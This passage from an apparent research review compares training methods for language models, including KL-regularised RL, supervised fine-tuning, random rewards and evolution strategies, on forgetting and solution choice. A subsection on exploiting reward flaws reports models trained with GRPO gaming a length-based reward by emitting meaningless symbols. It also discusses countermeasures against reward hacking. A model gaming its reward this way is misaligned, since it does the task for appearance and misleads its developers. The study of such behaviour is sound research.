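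Ordinary policy gradient does not meet this last condition, because it takes only a small step before it samples again. The error in each round is at least the remaining failure rate, which falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the total error grows without limit. At the junction, an exact fit would reach 2/3 left and 1/3 right in one round, whereas policy gradient with exact gradients ends up always turning left. The theorem therefore covers training that fits each filtered batch almost completely before drawing another, but not the small-step method that most people mean by policy gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form an exponential family.

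Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, so it moves the model towards them however unlikely they were at the start. On-policy training can use only answers that the model already gives. If every demonstration turned right at the junction, supervised fine-tuning would leave the agent at a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39, from the starting model, compared with 0.69 under policy gradient.

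### Forgetting at equal task performance

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the unmeasured property is how well a model still performs tasks outside the new training. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal scores on the new task. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

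Performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but it fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in mathematics. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and science came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so the Qwen model had to adopt their way of writing as well as solve the problems.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. To separate the effect of using wrong answers from that of on-policy sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. A version of REINFORCE that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which contrasts correct and incorrect answers from a fixed collection, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore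 mattered more than whether training used wrong ones.

The researchers looked for a measure that predicts forgetting in a much smaller task. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network first learned this task together with one about pictures of clothing. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and tracked its performance on the clothing task. In supervised runs, it learned arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In reinforcement learning runs, it was rewarded for any digit of the right parity.

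A quadratic curve in KL(π_base, π), measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting across methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the corresponding fit accounted for 71%.

Two further supervised runs show that the effect is not specific to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels came from the fully accurate distribution closest to the base model, and about the same amount when they came from a network already trained by reinforcement learning.

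This fit and the theorem use opposite directions of KL divergence. The direction matters when a policy abandons a good answer. For example, an agent that always turns left has a finite KL(π, π_base) but an infinite KL(π_base, π), because the base model sometimes turns right. In the digit task, the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Why divergence on a new task should damage performance on an old one remains unexplained, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

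### Answers the starting model rarely gives

On-policy training cannot reward an answer that the model never samples. Clay and colleagues tested this limit by rewarding models only when their output contained one exact line from a film. The table shows how often four unmodified models produced the line.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
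| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, so the comparison within one model is more informative. After supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's rate to 42.8%, training with the same reward raised it to 100%.

A more detailed reward can overcome the limit. With partial credit for text that resembled the line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when the reward checked only the final answer, and to 92.2% when it also gave credit for correct intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues could design such a reward because they already had the solution to that one problem. When the reward checks only the final answer, training will usually favour a method the base model often tries over an equally good one it almost never tries.

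### Training on random rewards

If the reward is a coin toss, every answer has the same expected reward, so the KL-penalised optimum is the base model and the expected policy gradient is zero. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a reward carries no information about correctness. Replacing the program that checks answers with any other leaves the probability of every possible training run unchanged.

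Some models nevertheless get better at mathematics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) review the early findings in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models specialised in mathematics made large gains on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. Several other model families did not show similar gains, and base Llama models got worse. Another group found signs that the Qwen models had seen MATH500 problems in pretraining, and suggested that random rewards only brought out memorised solutions. A third group found no consistent improvement.

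Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update, because it might favour whatever the model already prefers. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Chen and colleagues turned clipping off, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved, often more than with clipping on. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs without clipping are better evidence than this calculation, because the unclipped part averages zero and a small systematic push from clipping could outweigh it over many steps.

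Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If 14 of 16 sampled answers are correct, only two wrong answers can receive a reward by accident. They define the damage as the advantage that correct answers would have received under a true reward, minus what they receive under the random one. With n correct answers in a group of G, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. But this equals the full advantage under a true reward, so on average the correct answers gain nothing from the random one, however strong the model. The formula also gives the same damage for 2 correct answers out of 16 as for 14. It helps explain why accurate models have steadier training curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

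The experiments by Chen and colleagues fit the idea that the starting model's strength matters. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, it rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps before training became unstable. QwQ-32B improved when trained on harder competition problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on them. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the 7B model even on the easier set. Chen and colleagues conclude that memorised test problems do not account for the improvements. The 1.5B model's weaker results suggest that memorisation is not sufficient. But there are signs that the models R1-Distill-Llama-8B derives from were also trained on MATH500 problems, so its improvement does not show that memorisation is unnecessary.

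Clay and colleagues instead explain the effect of random rewards by the choice of prompts. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its two mathematics scores rose. When they used 10,000 prompts from ordinary conversations, one score barely changed and the other fell. They think repeated training on a narrow set of prompts concentrates the model on answers it already favours, which helps if those answers are right, while training on a broad set reinforces arbitrary behaviour everywhere.

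Their results with OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only partly support this. Random rewards on a broad set of prompts made its outputs more varied and eventually destroyed its performance on every benchmark they tracked. Random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts made its outputs slightly less varied, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. A model that is right 86% of the time should not lose most of its accuracy by concentrating on its preferred answers, so something else must also have changed. The broad set was also 100 times larger than the mathematics set, so it is hard to separate the effect of subject matter from that of repetition.

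Mao and colleagues held the answers and rewards fixed and changed only the model that learned from them. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, the next stage, which adds more carefully selected text. Each version generated a set of answers to new arithmetic problems, and the researchers then trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the mean gain in percentage points.

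| Answers from | Model trained | Start | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot be the whole explanation. The problems were new, so memorised test questions cannot be the whole explanation either. Large gains were rare, which the averages don't show. The 16 runs in the second row gained about 72 points in total, and 66.5 of those came from a single run that reached 80% by chance, while most of the others barely improved.

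The prompt also affects which results can arise by chance. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The random questions had no correct answers to reinforce, so the training must have made some existing ability easier to use. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

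Reachability is how far a model can improve from its current state under a given kind of training. Early in pretraining, OLMo-2 gained little even from correct rewards. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points, but this responsiveness did not last. Across the twelve mid-training versions tested, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three. Reachability is a useful measurement, but it does not identify what in the model's weights makes one version much more responsive than another.

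### 278 models with nearly the same pretraining loss

The KL-penalised optimum depends on the base model only through its output probabilities, so two base models with the same output probabilities on the training prompts have the same optimum on those prompts. If the two models compute those probabilities differently, the same further training may still generalise to new inputs in one model but not in the other.

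Yang and Park (2026) demonstrate this for supervised training in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. Their models learn about 5,175 cities from statements of relations between them, such as the distance between two cities. The statements identify cities only by number and don't give their coordinates, so a model has to work out the map from the relations. Yang and Park pretrained the same small six-layer transformer with 278 random seeds, which changed only the initial weights and the order of the data.

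They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each joined two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed cities from both regions and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

Final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park count a model as generalising only if it scores above 0.205, and 216 of the 278 models did not. Most of those 216 had still learned the fine-tuning task well. On new examples from within one region, median accuracy across all the models was 0.89.

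Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would succeed. Models with lower loss did somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41), but only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that scored 0.30 or more. To remove the remaining differences in loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each reached the same loss. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

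The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven pretrained models with 14 seeds each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in scores. They chose those seven to cover the full range of scores, which inflates the figure. With 43 models picked at random and ten fine-tuning seeds each, it was 73.6%. The advantage of a good pretraining seed does not come from its initial weights alone. When Yang and Park recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten models, a model's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights.

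### Copying representations and copying outputs

Yang and Park test the explanation that the models differ in their representations, the internal activations that stand for each city. In one experiment, they gave the network each city's true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy on the mixed test rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 0.17. Correct coordinates are therefore enough for good generalisation in this task.

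They next tried to transfer what a successful model had learned to two unsuccessful ones. To copy the representation, they continued pretraining the unsuccessful model on ordinary text, with an added penalty on the squared difference between its fifth-layer activations and the successful model's. They kept this penalty during fine-tuning. To copy the behaviour, they trained the unsuccessful model to match the successful one's next-token probabilities on the same text.

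| Treatment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying outputs with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Copying the representation, then ordinary fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copying the representation before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the outputs made model A and the successful model more alike. The KL divergence between them fell from 0.060 to 0.026, and their most likely next tokens agreed 83% of the time, up from 81%. But the ability to generalise still did not transfer. So two models can behave almost identically on the text used for pretraining and respond very differently to the same further training.

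Transferring the representation helps, but it works well only while the penalty keeps acting during fine-tuning, and it leaves both models far below the 0.90 that true coordinates made possible. Yang and Park copied the representation from each of 274 models into the same unsuccessful model. The resulting scores correlated at 0.70 with how well each source model generalised when a penalty held its representation steady during fine-tuning. In a shorter experiment with 29 source models, the gains did not track how well those models generalised after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning often reshapes the representation, so a model's score afterwards partly reflects that damage.

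Some gaps in pretraining were hard to repair later. In one variant, no pretraining statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalised. Adding the missing relations after pretraining did not help in any of 25 runs. Copying the representation of a model that had learned both regions together raised the score to 0.32.

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of language models with ten versions at each size, each pretrained with a different seed. The models learned invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in, and then had to combine them to name the person's country. For the worst of the ten 160-million-parameter models, copying a better model's representation raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a control that held the model to its own original representation.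 At 410 million parameters, copying from layers close to the output beat the control in 22 of 24 combinations of models and settings, while copying from earlier layers added little or nothing. Yang and Park chose these settings after a first attempt, with earlier layers and a heavier penalty, failed to beat the control. Copying the better model's outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, although the two models' most likely next tokens agreed more than 92% of the time.

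The wide spread across hundreds of seeds comes only from the synthetic map, and both Pythia models are very small by current standards. Yang and Park also fine-tuned on given answers, so their experiments do not establish how much the pretraining seed would matter if the model learned from rewards on its own attempts. They found no property of the representation that reliably identifies the good models in advance. The best predictor they tried was a linear readout of the correct angle from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Of the 27 models that ranked highest on it, seven were among the 15 good ones.

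## How perturbing the weights during search changes the solution found

Evolution strategies (ES) score copies of the weights with noise added, so they optimise the average reward of those copies rather than the reward of the unperturbed policy. Two policies that earn equal reward without noise can differ widely in that average.

### The average over a cloud of weights

Let θ be the list of weights and f(θ) the policy's average reward. At each step, ES draws N lists of random numbers ε₁ to ε_N, with every entry from a standard normal distribution, and measures the reward of each copy θ + σεᵢ. The number σ sets the size of the noise. The version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models then makes the update

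θ ← θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ,

where α is the step size and Zᵢ is the copy's reward minus the mean of the N rewards, divided by their standard deviation. Copies that beat the mean pull the weights towards their own noise, and copies below the mean push the weights away from theirs.

Apart from the rescaling of rewards, the update points on average up the gradient of a smoothed objective,

F(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)] ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) × tr(∇²f(θ)).

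The last factor is the sum of the reward's second derivatives with respect to each weight. At a peak these derivatives are negative or zero, so the second term penalises sharpness.

Suppose a policy has a single weight and its reward has two peaks of height 1. At a distance x from the peak, the reward is 1 − x²/2 near the first and 1 − 50x² near the second, so their curvatures are 1 and 100. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed heights are 0.995 and 0.5, so ES strongly favours the flatter peak. The sharper peak would need a height of 1.495 to match it, so ES can favour the flatter peak even when the sharper one has a higher reward. With σ = 0.01, the smoothed heights are 0.99995 and 0.995, which are nearly equal.

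ES may settle on a sharp peak even when the smoothed objective ranks a flatter one higher, because it moves uphill from its current position and the sharp peak may be nearer. It favours flatter solutions more reliably when the equally rewarded policies are connected. For example, if the reward is 1 − (1 + y²)x²/2, every point with x = 0 earns exactly 1, and gradient ascent stops wherever it first reaches this ridge. The smoothed objective on the ridge is 1 − σ²(1 + y² + σ²)/2, which still slopes up towards y = 0, the flattest point. ES therefore moves along the ridge towards y = 0 without any change in reward. This movement is slow. With the exact smoothed gradient, σ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, y takes about 700 updates to halve.

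### Humanoid controllers with equal reward

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which applied ES to large reinforcement learning problems, pointed out that the ES update resembles finite differences. This standard method estimates a slope by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) set out to show that ES is more than a noisy way to follow the ordinary gradient, despite this resemblance.

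The first experiments used landscapes of two variables. In one, a hill has a small hole at its summit where the reward drops to zero. With σ = 0.16, ES centred its cloud of perturbed copies in the hole. Most of the copies landed on the high ground around it and scored well, but the central weights, which a developer would normally deploy, earned the lowest reward in the landscape. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite differences did. In another landscape, the reward rises along a path that steadily narrows, and ES with σ = 0.12 stalled partway because too many copies landed outside it. The noise can therefore lower the reward of the solution found, as well as affect which of several equally rewarded solutions ES settles on.

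The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot that has to walk fast without wasting energy, controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues took ten controllers, all with a reward of about 6,000, from each of three methods: ES, a genetic algorithm and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). The genetic algorithm repeatedly copies the best-scoring networks with random mutations, while TRPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. They made 1,000 copies of each controller with noise added to the weights, averaged each copy's reward over 100 trials, and divided the median copy's reward by that of the original.

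When noise of σ = 0.02 was added to the weights, the ES controllers, which had been trained at that level, kept a significantly larger share of their reward than the others. The genetic algorithm's controllers had evolved with noise of only σ = 0.00224, and they did worse than the ES controllers even at that level. TRPO's controllers came second and beat the genetic algorithm's at either noise level, although TRPO never adds noise to the weights during training.

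That last result shows that perturbing weights during search is not enough to produce robustness, because a genetic algorithm does this too. The genetic algorithm selects each network on that network's own reward, whereas ES scores a point in weight space by the average reward of the perturbed copies around it. Lehman and colleagues leave open why TRPO does better than the genetic algorithm. Some of the advantage of ES could also come from the scale of its weights, because the test adds noise of the same absolute size to every network, which is a smaller relative change for a network with larger weights.

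### Whether the effect survives in large networks

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, argue that the difference between the two methods shrinks as the number of weights grows. Their proof uses the fact that all the copies of a large network lie at almost the same distance from the centre. With n weights, the noise added to a copy has an average length of about σ√n, but the standard deviation of that length stays near 0.7σ however large n becomes. Their version of finite differences divides each copy's change in reward by its distance, which doesn't change the estimate's direction when the distances are equal. It also subtracts the reward at the centre, but the effect of this averages out over many copies, so the two methods' estimates point in the same direction.

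The proof does not remove the preference for flat regions, because its finite differences take steps of length σ√n, which is about 8 for the humanoid controllers (0.02 × √167,000). If a peak has height 1 and curvature c in every direction, the reward at a distance of σ√n from the top is 1 − cσ²n/2. This equals the smoothed height that ES assigns to the peak, so a finite-difference method with steps this long penalises sharpness just as much. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the shared estimate matches the true gradient only when σ is small, and they suspect that ES works well only in that range.

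Larger networks need a smaller σ for the ES update to match the ordinary gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) proves that the update converges to the gradient as the number of weights d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. This threshold is plausible given the expansion of F, in which the sharpness penalty is σ²/2 times the sum of d second derivatives. If the typical second derivative stays the same size as d grows, the penalty disappears only when σ²d goes to zero.

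Researchers have not followed that schedule. The value of σ√d was about 8 for the humanoid controllers and 95 for a recent run on a language model with about four billion weights, which used σ = 0.0015. But the reward of a pretrained language model hardly changes when its weights move in most directions, so the sum of its second derivatives may grow much more slowly than d. The mathematics therefore allows an effect in large models but does not determine its size.

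### Evolution strategies and GRPO on the same language model

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the four-billion-weight model just mentioned. ES used 30 copies per update, and GRPO had no KL penalty. The four tasks, each with 200 training examples, were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics, chemistry, and yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on one task alone.

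| Task | Base model | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The researchers then trained the model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates for each. By the end, the ES model was 173 units from the base model and the GRPO model was 1.84 units away, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in the weights. Across the four stages, the ES distance was 87 to 107 times the GRPO distance. GRPO left about 88% of the weights essentially unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them.

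Outputs on other tasks also moved more under ES. After each training stage, Hoy and colleagues measured how far the stage had shifted outputs on the three tasks it did not train, using KL divergence. The median shift over three seeds was larger under ES in all twelve combinations of training stage and untrained task, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. For example, training on mathematics shifted the chemistry answers by 0.313 under ES and 0.010 under GRPO. Single runs varied widely, and in one GRPO run, training on chemistry shifted the reading answers by 4.4, more than any shift under ES. The average ratio of off-task to on-task drift was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but the ES ratio had a standard deviation of 0.41, so three seeds are too few to determine its size.

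Results on general benchmarks were mixed. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.7 points under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO.

The final ES and GRPO models are far apart, but they lie in different parts of one connected region of good solutions, which the two methods reached by moving in almost perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues mixed the models' weights in proportions of 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1, and accuracy on the four tasks did not drop sharply for any mixture. If a region of low reward separated the models, some of the mixtures should have landed in it.

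### The random-walk law

Most of the distance ES travels has nothing to do with the task. Suppose that the reward does not depend on the weights at all, so that the differences between copies are pure chance. The values Zᵢ still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the method rescales them. Averaging N noise vectors with these random values changes each weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. Over T updates and d weights, the variances add up, and the expected squared distance from the start is

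α²dT/N.

In Hoy and colleagues' run, α = 0.00075, d is about 4 billion and N = 30. After T = 100 updates, the squared distance should be 7,500, so the distance should be about 87. The measured distance was 87.28, and the predictions for later stages are equally accurate.

| ES updates | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
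| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

A random-walk law that assumes no learning predicts the movement of a model that did learn. The model can still learn because the useful part of each update points in a similar direction every time and accumulates, while the random part mostly falls in directions that do not affect the task. Hoy and colleagues calculate that, when the reward changes linearly with the weights, the share of an update's squared length along the gradient is at most about N/d, here roughly 8 parts in a billion. Their account idealises GRPO as gradient descent without noise, but GRPO's drift did not follow the random-walk law.

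ES keeps moving the weights just as fast after the task is learned and the reward levels off. It rescales even tiny differences in reward between copies to a standard deviation of 1, whereas GRPO gives every answer in a group zero advantage once all of them are correct.

The hundredfold gap also depends partly on the settings. Under the same law, using 3,000 copies per update instead of 30 would make the random part of the distance ten times smaller. The preference for flat regions comes from the smoothed objective itself, so a larger population makes it more precise without weakening it. A large random drift is therefore not evidence that ES favoured a flatter solution. Showing that for language models would require repeating Lehman and colleagues' test, adding equal noise to finished ES and GRPO models. A random walk can also end up in flat regions simply because they are larger, which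 is the starting point of the Bayesian accounts in the next section.

### Whether evolution strategies cause forgetting

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown examples and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed level. After 500 updates, the ES model was about a thousand times further from the base model than the GRPO model was, and they attribute the forgetting to these large, dense changes to the weights.

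Distance alone is a poor explanation, since *RL's Razor* found that it predicts forgetting much less well than KL divergence does. What matters is how sensitive the old skill is to the directions in which the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) works out the benchmark case of a step in a random direction, where the expected harm to an existing capability is proportional to the average curvature of its loss. The paper finds that ordinary fine-tuning departs systematically from this benchmark, but the drift under ES comes close to meeting its assumption. Putting the random-walk law into the same quadratic approximation gives an expected harm of

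(α²T/2N) × tr(F),

where F is the matrix of second derivatives of the old skill's loss. On this estimate forgetting grows in proportion to the number of updates, falls with the size of the population, and continues after the new task is learned. That is the pattern Abdi and colleagues saw.

Hoy and colleagues' April results fit it too. When they gave each task 300 updates instead of 100, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped markedly as training went on. With 100 updates, Qwen3-4B mostly kept its earlier gains, but the Countdown accuracy of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rose to 37.4% and then fell to 20.3% over the next three tasks. Under GRPO, Llama's Countdown accuracy ended at 40.3%. The Llama comparison used a single seed.

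The August reply, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, accepts that the drift is large but disputes its consequence. It reports on three models trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested on five other tasks. The ES models ended 41 to 44 times further from their starting points than the GRPO models. The next table gives the average change on the five other tasks in percentage points, calculated from the paper's task scores, for both single-answer accuracy and the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct.

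| Model | ES, one answer | GRPO, one answer | ES, 32 answers | GRPO, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

None of these averages looks like catastrophic forgetting, so ES does not necessarily cause it. The paper's claim that ES preserves other abilities better than GRPO holds when 32 answers are sampled per question, but reverses when only one is. ES also learned less of the training task than GRPO, so these comparisons are not at equal reward. Under ES, single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.9 and 3.9 points in the two smaller models and fell by 0.8 in the largest, while under GRPO it rose by 7.8, 7.0 and 0.5.

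*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* attributes the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. An experiment by Hoy and colleagues suggests that overfitting is not the only cause. They moved models step by step along the direction in which ES had changed the weights, and then along random directions, and performance on MMLU and IFEval declined similarly. Random directions don't depend on the training data, so overfitting can't explain the decline along them. Drift and overfitting may both contribute, and a run that varied the population size while keeping the examples and the number of updates fixed would help to separate their effects.

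The August paper gives further evidence that most of the drift does not contribute to the improvement. Its researchers reset the smallest weight changes to zero and found that accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until only a small fraction of the changes remained. They conclude that a small share of larger changes produces the improvement. However, sorting changes by size partly sorts them by chance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 79% of the changes were below 0.001 and 92% were below 0.0015, close to the 94% that a bell curve fitted to the first figure would predict for the second. The location of the largest changes is harder to attribute to chance, since in two models most of the top hundred were in normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. Hoy and colleagues likewise found that the weights in these layers departed most from a random walk.

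### Keeping several correct answers

The difference between one answer and 32 in the table above matters for ties in training reward, because a model does better with 32 attempts if it keeps different ways of reaching a correct answer. Across the three models and six tasks, GRPO fell below the base model in 15 of 18 comparisons with both 16 and 32 answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B's output dropped substantially during GRPO training but changed little under ES. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also reports that ES leaves a broader distribution of solutions than reinforcement learning.

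*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* attributes this to the variety among the perturbed copies. If one copy solves a problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, one attempt from each gives at least one success 91% of the time. Two attempts from a single model with the same average, 0.5, do so 75% of the time. But the developer keeps only the central model, and the proof that the advantage carries over to it assumes that its success rates stay close to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies. A simpler possibility is that ES changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did and so preserved more of the base model's variety, which may account for much of the gap between the two methods. This cannot explain why ES also scored higher than the base model on average, although for Qwen2.5-7B that gain was only about 0.1 points over the six tasks.

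### Exploiting flaws in the reward

Qiu and colleagues claimed in September 2025 that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not want. Their evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly. Each question had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a primary colour, and the reward depended only on how close the model's answer was to that length. Three meaningless symbols therefore earn the same reward as "Red", so something other than the reward must determine whether the model learns to give correct answers or meaningless ones of the same length.

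GRPO sometimes produced the meaningless symbols when it had no KL penalty or a weak one (weight 0.01). Stronger penalties prevented this. ES had no penalty and never produced them at either of its two settings. Over four runs each, the better ES setting reached an average reward of 0.919 with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the base model, and the best GRPO setting reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59. Rewards also varied much less between ES runs. The GRPO averages exclude runs that hacked the reward.

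Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that GRPO samples every token at random, so it may happen to sample a single symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it, whereas each ES copy in their experiments always chose its most likely token. The second is that ES optimises reward averaged over nearby weights, and a hacked solution may be a narrow peak surrounded by weights that score badly. They tested neither explanation directly. They did not measure whether the models that produced symbols were more sensitive to noise than those that produced words, and smoothing would not remove a flaw that many nearby weight settings exploit equally well. The lower divergence suggests a third explanation, that ES stayed closer to a base model that already answered in words. Hoy and colleagues also found lower on-task divergence for ES on their first task, but higher divergence on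 tasks it was not training.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for a link between flatness and reward hacking. It derives a connection between how flat a solution is and how accurate a learned reward model remains there. It also adds a penalty on the size of the gradient to ordinary reinforcement learning, which steers training towards flatter regions. With this penalty, models no longer hacked a language model that graded their mathematics, and they did not fixate on the answer format when fixed rules set the reward. These results make the flatness explanation more credible, but they do not show that flatness protected the ES models, whose reward came from a length formula rather than a learned model.

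### Robust weights and robust behaviour

The noise in ES changes the weights, while the distribution shifts that developers worry about change the inputs, so a policy can withstand one and fail under the other. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and suppose that the reward is 1 − (ab − 1)²/2. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 give the same output for every input, so they respond identically to any distribution shift. However, the magnitudes of the reward's curvature along the two weights add up to 2 at the first setting and 4.25 at the second. ES favours the first setting because noise with σ = 0.1 lowers its average reward by about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for the second.

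There is still reason to expect some connection between tolerating weight changes and tolerating input changes. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a small change in x has the same effect on the output as a particular change in W. A network that tolerated every weight change of a given size would therefore also tolerate the matching input changes. But ES rewards only average tolerance of random weight changes, and a random change to thousands or billions of weights almost never points in the one direction that matches a given input change.

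Lehman and colleagues suggest that networks robust to weight noise might also cope better with noise in their surroundings or with new opponents, but leave this to future work. Qiu and colleagues say that ES solutions should better resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), but the experiments described above do not test this.

In reinforcement learning, weight noise can also expose the policy to unfamiliar states. On the three-by-three grid, the policy that goes right twice and then up twice never enters the top-left corner, but some noisy copies may go up first and reach that corner. If they then push against the wall forever, the average reward falls, which pushes ES towards weights that handle the corner correctly. This works only for states that the noise is large enough to reach. A language model trained on a fixed list of questions benefits less, because weight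 noise changes the text each copy writes but not the questions.

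## How the number and simplicity of solutions affect the choice

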